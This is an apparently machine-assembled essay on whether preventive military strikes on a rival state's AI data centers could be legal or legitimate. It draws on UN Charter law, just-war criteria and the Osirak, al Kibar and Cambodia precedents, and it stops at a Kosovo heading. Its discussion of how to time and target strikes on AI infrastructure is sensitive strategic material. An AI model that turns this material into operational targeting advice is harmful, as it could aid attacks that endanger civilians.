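# Preventive military action against a rival's AI program: how its legitimacy is argued and judged

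## What preventive force is and how it is judged

In a preventive attack, a state uses force against a danger it expects to face later, even though no attack is imminent. Governments and scholars have argued about such attacks for decades, mostly over nuclear reactors and suspected weapons programs. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. In one scenario, a state believes that a rival is months away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The rival has not threatened to attack anyone, but the state fears that it will have no good options once the system exists, so it considers destroying the data centers that train it. The dispute is over whether the state could justify doing so and who would accept the justification. This scenario has already reached policy debate. Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers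 and AGI* (2026) urged Washington to prepare for contingencies in Chinese AI development, including strikes on data centers.

A frontier AI program, one that builds the most capable models, needs specialized chips, data centers to house and cool them, a very large supply of electricity, and researchers and engineers, who are scarce. It produces model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training and that determine what it can do. Weights are a file, and the owner can keep copies elsewhere, so a model could survive bombing that destroyed the means of training and running it.

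The buildings are much easier to hit. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that data centers are big, immobile, mostly above ground and slow to replace. They have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and developers first planned one campus in the United Arab Emirates at ten square miles. Martin adds that a government might want to hit them because AI increasingly underpins markets and countries' ability to project strength. AGI would strengthen that motive, because a system that could do research might speed up work on weapons, cyberattacks and AI itself, and the first state to have it might pull ahead faster than others could follow. The case for striking early rests on this forecast, which is disputed.

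### Prevention and preemption

A preemptive attack, by contrast, is meant to stop an attack that the defender believes is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force on June 5, 1967. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and Israel met little criticism at the UN, as Deeks (2015) recounts in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. An example of preventive force is Israel's bombing in September 2007 of a site near al Kibar, Syria, which the CIA later identified as a nearly complete nuclear reactor. Syria was still some time away from producing material for a bomb, and further from having one.

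Striking a rival that is still training an AI model and has no known plan to attack would be preventive, like Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's al Kibar reactor, because the danger may or may not arrive. A strike might count as preemptive if the rival had finished its system and was about to use it against another country's power grid.

The older literature uses "preemption" and "prevention" inconsistently. Deeks uses three terms, adding a middle category for attacks that are likely in the near future but not yet imminent. The 2002 National Security Strategy of the United States used "preemptively" for action against threats whose time and place remained uncertain, which is prevention. *Just Strike* (Huntsman 2018), a thesis by a US Air Force major, blames this kind of usage for preemption's bad reputation.

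### The Charter and the Caroline

Jus ad bellum is the law on resorting to force. A separate body of law, jus in bello, governs how armies fight once a war has begun, including what they may target. Jus ad bellum starts from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which bars members from threatening or using force against any other state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter has two express exceptions to this ban.

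One legal basis for preventive force is authorization by the Security Council. Under Article 39 the Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists, and under Article 42 it may take military action if it considers other measures inadequate. Neither article requires an attack to be imminent, and Deeks treats it as beyond dispute that the Council can authorize preventive force. In 2004 a UN panel on new threats told states with good arguments for prevention to take them to the Council. The obstacle for AI is Article 27, which requires the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no permanent member opposed. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on force. The United States and China lead the world in AI and hold permanent seats, so each could veto a resolution authorizing force against its own program.

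The other exception is self-defense, for which a state needs no permission in advance. Article 51 preserves the "inherent" right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. The article leaves open whether a state may act before an attack occurs.

On that point, lawyers go back to the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Upper Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it in December 1837. The American minister in London demanded redress in May 1838, in a note quoted in *The case of Alexander McLeod* that called the raid "a breach of American sovereignty." Secretary of State Daniel Webster then wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and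 no moment for deliberation," which is the requirement of necessity. He added that the force must do nothing unreasonable or excessive, which is the requirement of proportionality.

The formula remains the traditional starting point for any claim to strike first, even though the raid itself may have been a response to an attack already under way, as O'Meara (2022) notes in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*. A government that has months to watch a rival's training run would struggle to meet the formula, because it has time to deliberate and usually some choice of means.

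### Three readings of Article 51

On the strict reading, a state may use force only after an armed attack has begun. Jurists such as Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin took this from the plain words of the article. A practical argument also supports it, since if states may strike first, each has a reason to do so before the other does. Deeks considers the strict reading a minority view today. But a 2010 survey of state practice by the legal scholar Tom Ruys, which O'Meara endorses, found that a large group of states had consistently opposed any right to act before an attack. In *Weapons of Legal Justification*, published in an Iranian law journal, Naderi (2025) argues that the apparent movement away from the strict reading comes from Western scholars and military manuals citing one another. The complaint has some substance, since the explicit recent statements that O'Meara examines come largely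 from Britain and its close allies.

The imminence reading also allows force against an attack that is about to happen. Chatham House (2005), the London policy institute, described this view as "widely, though not universally, accepted." The UN panel of 2004 endorsed it, provided that no other means would deflect the attack and the response was proportionate. Its supporters reply to the strict reading that no state with the means to act would wait to be attacked first. According to the Morning Star, Norway's foreign minister applied the same test in 2026, when he told reporters that Israel's strike on Iran had not met it. The International Court of Justice has twice declined to rule on the matter, so the legal status of the imminence reading remains unsettled.

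The preventive reading would extend self-defense to threats that have not taken shape. O'Meara finds that state practice supporting it is "virtually non-existent" outside the United States and Israel. Britain has rejected the doctrine, as has the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half of the world's states. Even the United States appeared in 2016 to return to requiring that a threat be imminent. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo, the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms.

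The more serious challenge to the rules comes from attempts to broaden the meaning of "imminent." Some states and scholars now consider not only how soon an attack will come, but also how grave it would be, how capable and hostile the attacker is, and whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to act. The British jurist Christopher Greenwood, whom Deeks quotes, reasoned that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional attack would not, because the population would have no effective protection once an attack with such weapons began. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends this looser test and rejects the argument that the positions of states using it count for little just because other states have stayed silent.

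Anyone who wanted to justify a strike on an AI program as self-defense would probably argue along these lines, with AGI in place of the bomb. But even O'Meara, who reads the looser test sympathetically and accepts that context may matter, still requires a "positively identified future armed attack" and a situation in which force is the only reasonable choice. A latent threat does not qualify, however grave. Terry Gill, a professor emeritus of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that if the timing of the attack no longer matters, self-defense becomes almost the same thing as preventive war. On either account, the approach of AGI would not be enough, and the attacking state would need evidence that the rival intended to use it to carry out an armed attack.

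### The just-war criteria

People also judge wars by moral standards older than the Charter. The just-war tradition commonly sets six conditions for going to war:

- Just cause: the state is responding to a grave wrong, typically an attack on itself or on others.
- Right intention: it fights to right that wrong, and not for territory or advantage.
- Legitimate authority: the decision belongs to people with the public standing to make it.
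- Last resort: no peaceful alternative offers a reasonable hope of success.
- Proportionality: the good that the war can be expected to do outweighs the harm.
- Prospect of success: force has a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.

Most of these conditions are hard to meet before an attack. Huntsman tries to specify when a defender could meet them. He argues that imminence depends more on when the defender must decide than on when the attack would land, because a commander's last window of opportunity may come well before any missile is launched. He also requires a justified belief that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, and a strategy proportionate to the moral risk of being wrong. Some philosophers would permit preventive force in more cases than Huntsman does, in a debate that the 2003 invasion of Iraq made urgent.

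Right intention is especially hard to establish in the case of AI, because a state that destroys a competitor's data centers gains in the race whether or not it sincerely feared the technology. Other governments will therefore suspect that the stated fear is a pretext. The prospect of success is also doubtful, because the model weights and the engineers may survive the strike.

### Legality and legitimacy

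An act is legal if it conforms with law and legitimate if others accept it as rightful, and it can be one without the other. The bombing of Al Kibar, for example, came nowhere near satisfying the Caroline formula, yet almost no government criticized it. Deeks offers several possible reasons: Syria had built the reactor in secret, it had few friends, and the CIA published a detailed case about what the building was. Perhaps states were also becoming more tolerant of force against such weapons, though Deeks concedes that one episode cannot prove it.

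Gill, in his Lieber Institute article, argues against treating that silence as a change in the law. A new customary rule requires states to believe that the law permits the conduct, and silence is poor evidence of that belief. He does accept that some force may be unlawful but excusable, and names as candidates the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo and al Kibar itself. In each case, he thinks, a negotiated settlement was virtually out of reach and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required. These conditions are demanding, and a state that struck an AI program while talks were still possible would not meet the first.

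Legitimacy is harder to establish than legality because there is no text to consult. The evidence consists of UN votes, official statements, scholars' judgments and later reassessment. Votes put governments on record, but one veto can stop a Council resolution that most members support. What official statements avoid is often more informative than what they say. Fortune (2026) reported that on February 28, 2026, the UN Secretary-General told the Council that American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran violated the Charter. Canada and Australia backed the American action that same day. Britain, France and Germany said they had taken no part, and did not say whether the action was legal. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) attributes such caution partly to dependence on Washington and fear of its retaliation. Scholars risk less by speaking plainly, although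 Naderi's complaint about who cites whom applies to them. Reassessment years later can draw on facts that nobody had at the time, but people may then approve of a reckless decision because it happened to turn out well.

### Precedents for force against AI

By mid-October 2026 no state had used force with the declared aim of halting a rival's AI development. Ukraine came closest. On October 8 its drones shut down a data center at Sasovo that held two of the three supercomputers with which Yandex, the Russian technology company, develops its AI model. More strikes on Yandex followed, and on October 14 drones hit Russia's largest data center, owned by Sberbank, the country's other leading AI developer. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* described the strikes as apparently aimed at Moscow's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI.

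President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a different reason, saying that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and Ukraine responded "in mirror-like fashion," according to bdnews24's *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). The order of events supports him. Ukrainian officials cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* said Russian strikes in late September had disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Russia was also unlikely to be close to AGI. Sberbank puts its own lag behind the leaders at up to nine months, while Martin's Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Russian university's estimate of three to five years. Because the two countries had already been at war for more than four years, the strikes raise questions more about lawful targets than about starting a war. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in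 the Gulf in March 2026 also came during a war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified them by saying the sites supported enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026).

The older cases, which involve reactors, invasions and humanitarian wars, are therefore precedents only by analogy. The nuclear cases are the closest, but they differ from AI in ways that would make a strike on an AI program harder to defend. A treaty limits who may build nuclear weapons, and inspectors can visit declared reactors, but states have agreed on no comparable limit for AGI. After the strike on al Kibar, the CIA could show pictures of a reactor, whereas a data center looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous system or running a taxi service. The Yandex sites did both kinds of work, and when they went down, Russians lost navigation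 and food ordering, among other services.

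## Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed a French-built nuclear reactor outside Baghdad. Iraq was not attacking Israel at the time, and the reactor had never run. The raid is the closest precedent for a single strike on a rival's AI program, because Israel hit a civilian technology site that might have served a weapons program. It is also unusually well documented, since the UN Security Council debated it over nine meetings and Iraqi scientists later described how their government responded.

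### The raid

Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined and instead sold Iraq a research reactor and a smaller companion, which together became known as Osirak. The design was a poor source of plutonium. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the site, and French technicians were to stay there until 1989. Israel still had reason to worry. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon," as the political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

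Israel first tried to stop the project by other means. It lobbied France and Italy, which was supplying laboratory equipment, and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant where the reactor cores awaited shipment, and they may also have killed three scientists working for Iraq. None of this stopped the project. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had by then decided that Israel would have to bomb the reactor, according to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of preemptive and preventive attacks for the US Air Force. In October 1980 his cabinet agreed by ten votes to six. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among the doubters, who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and feared the political consequences of a raid.

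Israeli leaders also wanted to strike before the main reactor was fueled and running, which they expected by July 1981, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive fallout over Iraqi civilians. Begin had another reason to hurry, as his party seemed likely to lose that summer's election and he expected a Labor government to call off the attack.

Eight F-16s, each with two 2,200-pound bombs, flew more than 650 miles through Jordanian and Saudi airspace and destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for the reactor a year earlier. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, while RAND reports nine Iraqis killed or injured and one French technician killed. Iraq's foreign minister spoke of "many civilian casualties"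 at the UN Security Council's 2280th meeting on June 12.

### Israel's case and the replies

Israel's delegate, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that in destroying Osirak his country was exercising "its inherent and natural right of self-defence." Israel pointed first to Iraq's hostility. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, had never signed a cease-fire and did not recognize Israel as a state. Israel then argued that the reactor's real purpose was to make weapons. Begin said that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs," and a handful would have been enough to destroy a country of Israel's size. Israeli leaders doubted that the threat of retaliation would restrain him. Israel also argued that diplomacy had failed and that bombing the reactor once it was running would endanger Baghdad. On this reasoning, June 1981 was close to Israel's last chance to defend itself,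 even though any Iraqi attack was years away.

Ireland's delegate told the UN Security Council that Israel, besides defending the raid, claimed a right to act the same way in future, which he called "deeply worrying." He described the attack as pre-emptive, though it was preventive.

Opponents replied first that building Osirak was not an armed attack, so Article 51 did not apply. One delegate told the UN Security Council that there had been "no legitimate self-defense; there was aggression." An attack was not imminent either, since Israeli intelligence had estimated in 1979 that Iraq could test a crude device by 1985, four years after the raid. Israel also could not meet the Caroline formula, which requires a threat that leaves "no moment for deliberation," because its cabinet had deliberated and voted eight months before the planes took off.

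The most damaging reply came from Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, at the UN Security Council's 2288th meeting on June 19. His inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material in January. He said Iraq could cheat in two ways. It could remove the highly enriched fuel, but inspectors would notice because they counted and identified the fuel elements. Or it could breed up to about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, which anyone looking into the reactor would see. Israel had also claimed that the raid destroyed a secret laboratory 40 meters underground, a figure it later corrected to four. Eklund said inspectors knew the vault, which housed the control-rod machinery, and that its thick concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium. He concluded that Israel had attacked the safeguards system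 as well as the reactor.

Eklund was defending his own agency, and some of the criticism of it was fair. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, saying the site was unsafe. It had also imposed wartime blackouts, which could have made cameras useless. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that inspections would probably fail. Reiter finds this unpersuasive. French technicians stayed on site during the 1980 interruption and were to file daily reports. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool and used up extra fuel that only France could replace.

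Iraq also attacked Israel's motives. Its foreign minister devoted much of his speech to Israel's own secret nuclear program, and argued that Israel wanted nuclear weapons to help it expand. Most other states probably already believed that Israel benefited from being the only nuclear power in the region. But governments could condemn the raid without doubting Israel's sincerity. President Ronald Reagan said that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move," but the United States still condemned the raid.

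### Resolution 487

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 487 unanimously on June 19, with the United States voting in favor. The resolution "strongly condemns the military attack by Israel in clear violation of the Charter" and calls on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in the future. It describes the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime and affirms the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programs. It also calls on Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It considers Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" but imposes no sanctions on Israel.

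That last omission largely explains the American vote. The raid had surprised the Reagan administration and embarrassed it, because Israel had used American jets that US law allowed it to use only in legitimate self-defense. The administration suspended further F-16 deliveries. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a tough response. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment," according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, which draws on declassified documents. Reagan approved Haig's plan on June 12, the day the Council opened its debate, as the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid* records. Three days later his national security advisor told him that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken US law, and that he should treat the matter as political.

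The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that the United States condemned the raid mainly because Israel had not exhausted diplomatic means and because the attack had damaged the confidence that the Middle East peace process needed. She added that Washington would approve nothing "unfairly punitive." Her first reason matters more for later cases, because she criticized Israel for acting too soon and left open whether a state that had tried everything else might strike at a distant threat. The resolution itself contains no such opening, but a government seeking to justify a preventive attack could cite her speech.

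Israel faced few practical penalties for the raid. Begin's party won the election, and the suspension of F-16 deliveries lasted only until August. In September 1982 the American delegation walked out of the IAEA after members voted to reject Israel's credentials, and the United States did not resume full participation until the following February.

### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

For years the popular view was that the strike had delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the American job easier. Opinion shifted in Israel's favor after that war, when inspectors found that Iraq had been running a nuclear weapons program far larger than anyone outside had realized. Many people inferred that without the raid, the coalition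 would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq. RAND challenges this inference, noting that the raid may have helped produce the program that inspectors found.

How much Osirak contributed to an Iraqi bomb depends on how much plutonium it could have made. Reiter collected the estimates, which varied widely:

| Source of estimate | Plutonium output |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | about 1 kg a year |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg a year |
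| France | about 4 kg a year |
| Israel | about 8 kg a year |
| An IAEA official | one bomb's worth every four years |
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | one bomb's worth in 10 to 30 years |

Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The Israeli figure was not absurd, since Eklund gave the same number for a core surrounded by a uranium blanket, and the CIA thought a blanket might yield 10 kilograms. But both Eklund and the CIA thought Iraq would have had great difficulty hiding a blanket. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether inspectors and French technicians would have caught Iraq cheating, and most of the evidence suggests they would have. France was also trying to switch Iraq to a lower-grade fuel that was useless for a bomb and less suited to producing plutonium. Declassified American documents, described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981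 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), strongly suggest that the Europeans building Osirak had secretly contained Iraq's ambitions before the raid.

After the attack, Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons program. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was destroyed, while it worked on enriching uranium at sites they did not know about. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb once these were running in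 1993 or 1994.

The growth in staff and budget is an imperfect measure of Iraq's determination to build a bomb, because part of it reflects a harder technical task. Enriching uranium takes more people and equipment than running a reactor that France had already built. Reiter also relies in places on Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear physicist whose coauthor came to believe that he exaggerated.

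Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, argues mainly that losing the reactor forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a harder task that presented problems it could not solve. As proof, he cites Iraq's lack of a bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli figure. He adds that Iraq had not solved other problems, such as making the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, and probably would not have had a bomb by 1991 with either plutonium or enriched uranium.

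Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. She finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult path, as Tamsett argued. But it also triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, and ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. She interviewed Jafar and other scientists and found that the nuclear effort was in "drift" just before the raid, with little direction or organization. In her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she writes that Iraq meant Osirak to provide know-how for a later, uninspected reactor and did not plan to make weapons plutonium in Osirak itself.

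This last finding seems to conflict with Saddam's own words. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty, and Bennett Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, notes that he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed one. Both can be true if Saddam wanted a bomb but had not yet organized a serious effort to build it. In that case Israel was right that he wanted a bomb but wrong about the reactor, and the raid gave him both a motive to organize and an excuse to stop working under French supervision. His invasion of Kuwait in 1990 finally led to the end of the program, though American bombing missed significant parts of it and inspectors had to find and destroy the rest.

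### Other attacks on nuclear programs

One case cannot settle whether strikes work. Fuhrmann and fellow political scientist Sarah Kreps tried to compare all attacks on nuclear facilities, examining 16 between 1942 and 2007 in *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011). Most took place during ongoing wars, including Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. The wartime attacks were less successful because pilots often missed or did not know where the important targets were. Peacetime attacks delayed the target country's program, but only modestly.

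Their data also show that strikes have delayed programs when the attacker moved long before the threat was imminent, which is when international law gives the least support for striking. Early strikes have worked partly because Iraq and Syria each had one main facility on which the whole program depended when Israel attacked. Fuhrmann points out that a mature program has many. By the time a threat is clear enough to justify a strike legally, the program usually has too many facilities to destroy.

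*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) examines every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, to find out what predicts an attack. An attack was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict or if the target had a highly authoritarian government. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states that felt sufficiently threatened. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the data and code from the journal version (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the judgments about which plans counted as serious.

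The finding that fear of condemnation makes little difference is harder to accept, because leaders who held back have mentioned that fear. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Indian officials later cited fear of international condemnation. The United States decided against bombing Chinese facilities in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, partly because the military consequences looked too severe. Such worries may decide close cases but have little effect on the overall pattern, which past wars and the character of the target government largely explain. If that pattern holds, other governments' disapproval would be unlikely to deter a state convinced that a hostile autocracy was about to build a decisive weapon.

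### The 2007 strike in Syria

Few leaders condemned Israel's strike on al Kibar, although the legal objections were the same as in 1981. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the site, partly because he thought striking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would bring "severe blowback." Fuhrmann notes that some observers took the silence to mean that other governments secretly welcomed the result.

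The reasons Deeks gives for the silence after the raid on al Kibar, including Syria's secrecy and its lack of friends, seem stronger in comparison with Osirak. Iraq had bought its reactor openly from a permanent member of the Security Council. In 1981 the head of the IAEA could testify that his inspectors had found nothing wrong, and delegates from 32 states outside the Council, in addition to Iraq and Israel, took seats at the final meeting. Syria had built al Kibar with North Korean help, and after the raid it bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Destroying that evidence left Syria in a weak position to complain about the attack.

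The Syrian strike also seems to have worked better. Ramberg cites it as a sign that bombing can end a nuclear effort if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild.

A large AI program would look more like Osirak in both respects. Its data centers are commercial property that serves ordinary customers, and a major power has many allies and trading partners who would object to losing them. The program's engineers would also know how to start again.

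### From reactors to training runs

Braut-Hegghammer's brief offers a hypothesis about when a strike slows a nuclear program and when it speeds one up. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. If a state is partway to making its own bomb material, a strike could have either effect. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has powerful people at home with a stake in continuing, so an attack may push it to finish. The hypothesis rests on so few cases that it is only a plausible conjecture. But if it holds for AI, a strike on a leading developer in the United States or China would be the kind most likely to speed a program up, since both countries already know how to train frontier models.

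A strike on an AI program could delay only the physical part of the work, since the model weights and the engineers may survive it. After one attack, the developer would also have strong reason to spread its chips among hidden or hardened sites, as Iraq did with its nuclear program. Outsiders would then know less about the program than before. Even a delay of a few months might still appeal to an attacker in a close race, where a short lead could be decisive. But a rival with a frontier AI program could probably hit the attacker's data centers in return, whereas Israel could bomb Osirak without much fear that Iraq would respond in kind.

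The timing of a strike would be harder to judge for an AI program than it was for Osirak. Israel had until the reactor was fueled to act, and it could follow the approach of that date fairly easily because France had contracted to supply the fuel and the IAEA had counted the first delivery. The nearest equivalent in AI is the end of a training run. Destroying the data center before then could interrupt the work, though saved copies of the partly trained model might allow it to resume elsewhere. Once training ends, the owner can move the finished weights, and bombing the building achieves much less. Satellites can show construction and cooling equipment, but they can't show what a model is learning or how far along it is, and even the developer may not know what the model can do until it has been tested. An attacker would have to rely on spies, leaks and guesswork about future abilities. Such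 estimates were difficult even for Osirak, a known reactor design under international inspection, where Israel's estimate of the plutonium was eight times the CIA's.

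## Humanitarian claims: Cambodia in 1979 and Kosovo in 1999

Israel said it bombed Osirak to protect Israelis. In a humanitarian intervention, a state says it is using force in another state, without that state's consent, to protect the people there. This justification could matter for AI because some researchers believe that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people across all strategically important tasks, could kill everyone. If they are right, a state that stopped a rival's ASI project would save the rival's population along with its own. Other governments would still have to believe that this was the reason. They disbelieved Vietnam when it invaded Cambodia, but many of them believed NATO when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

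### Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took power in Cambodia in April 1975. In less than four years, perhaps 1.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. The United Nations University's *Kampuchea (1978–1981)* (2024) recounts that the Khmer Rouge army also attacked Vietnamese border towns. Vietnam invaded on December 25, 1978, captured Phnom Penh within two weeks and installed a friendly government. The mass killing stopped, and Vietnamese troops stayed until September 1989.

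The former British diplomat David Hannay (2001), in *Humanitarian Interventions*, counts Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia among several Cold War invasions that governments could "quite reasonably" have presented as mainly humanitarian. But Vietnam's leaders did not try to present it that way, according to Quinn-Judge (2011), in *Fraternal aid, self-defence, or self-interest?*, and the war looked to many observers like a classic annexation.

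Vietnam told the UN Security Council in January 1979 that there had been two separate wars, its own defense against Khmer Rouge attacks and an uprising that Cambodians had mounted against Pol Pot on their own. The first account was partly true, but self-defense could hardly justify replacing the Khmer Rouge government, only driving its raiders back. Vietnam needed the second account to explain how the government had fallen. Few states outside the Soviet bloc believed it, because Vietnamese divisions had done most of the fighting and now occupied the country.

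Pleading self-defense was probably still the safer choice, because no accepted rule allowed a state to invade to stop another government's crimes. MERIP's *Can Military Intervention Be Humanitarian?* (1994) reports critics' view that states had abused the older customary doctrine of humanitarian intervention so often that it had become worthless. It adds that over the previous 40 years, other states had refused to accept any unilateral intervention of this kind as legitimate.

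On January 15, 1979, thirteen of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted for a draft resolution calling on foreign forces to withdraw from Cambodia, but the Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally, vetoed it. France's delegate argued in the debate that it would be extremely dangerous to treat a regime's detestable character as grounds for outsiders to overthrow it. In February, France told the Council that peace in the region depended on "scrupulous respect" for each state's independence and territorial integrity.

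### Cambodia's seat at the UN

In September 1979 both the government running Cambodia, which owed its position to Vietnam, and the ousted Khmer Rouge government wanted to represent the country in the UN General Assembly. The question went first to a committee of nine states that checks delegates' credentials. The UN General Assembly's *First report of the Credentials Committee* (1979) records its members' arguments. The American delegate said his country abhorred what the Khmer Rouge had done, but that the committee had to decide only whether their credentials were valid. Senegal's delegate said it was not the committee's job to decide whether a government was good or bad, and objected that those who had changed a government by force now wanted recognition. The committee accepted the Khmer Rouge delegation by six votes to three.

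Congo's delegate had suggested leaving Cambodia's seat empty, and the Soviet Union and Panama supported the idea. This would have denied recognition both to a government installed by an invader and to one responsible for mass murder. Pakistan's delegate replied that the rules and past practice did not allow it, and the committee never voted on the suggestion.

The full Assembly approved the committee's report on September 21 by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions. When the Assembly returned to the question in 1980, Czechoslovakia's delegate said it was again being asked to recognize "a gang of murderers." The Khmer Rouge delegation kept the seat by 74 votes to 35, with 32 abstentions, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN* (1980) reported.

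The Assembly also voted on the invasion itself. On November 14, 1979, it voted 91 to 21, with 29 abstentions, to adopt *The situation in Kampuchea* (1979), which called for the withdrawal of all foreign forces. It returned to the subject every year, and its eleventh resolution, *The situation in Kampuchea* (1989), still deplored "foreign armed intervention and occupation" two months after Vietnam announced that its last troops had left.

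### How far the Cold War shaped the verdict

Many of Vietnam's critics had interests of their own. China was the Khmer Rouge's main backer and invaded Vietnam in February 1979. The United States had established full diplomatic relations with China that January and saw Vietnam as a Soviet client. Thailand and its neighbors feared that Vietnam would not stop at Cambodia. The Soviet delegate accused some states of inconsistency, telling the UN General Assembly (1979) that they had rejected a Cambodian claimant in 1973 because it did not hold the capital but were now backing one that had just lost it. The Soviet Union was inconsistent too. It had raised no objection to the Khmer Rouge's credentials in 1978, after most of the killing, but accused the regime of genocide a year later.

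Tanzania's overthrow of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in April 1979 suggests that states judged similar conduct partly by who had done it. Tanzania, like Vietnam, pleaded self-defense, and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted by the human rights organization DAWN, concludes that any humanitarian motives were "far from paramount." Yet neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly condemned Tanzania. Amin had few allies, and the superpowers had little at stake in Uganda. The comparison with Vietnam is imperfect, because Amin had seized Tanzanian territory first and Tanzania's troops left within about two years.

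Cold War interests explain the vote on Cambodia's UN seat better than they explain the vote on Vietnam's withdrawal. A government that only wanted to avoid rewarding an invasion could have pressed for the seat to stay empty. The 91 states that voted for Vietnam to withdraw included Botswana, Bhutan and Barbados, which had little part in the Cold War. Small states with stronger neighbors have good reason to defend the rule against invasion, even when they detest the government that benefits. A small state that built or hosted large AI data centers would have the same reason to object to a strike on another country's.

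### NATO's bombing over Kosovo

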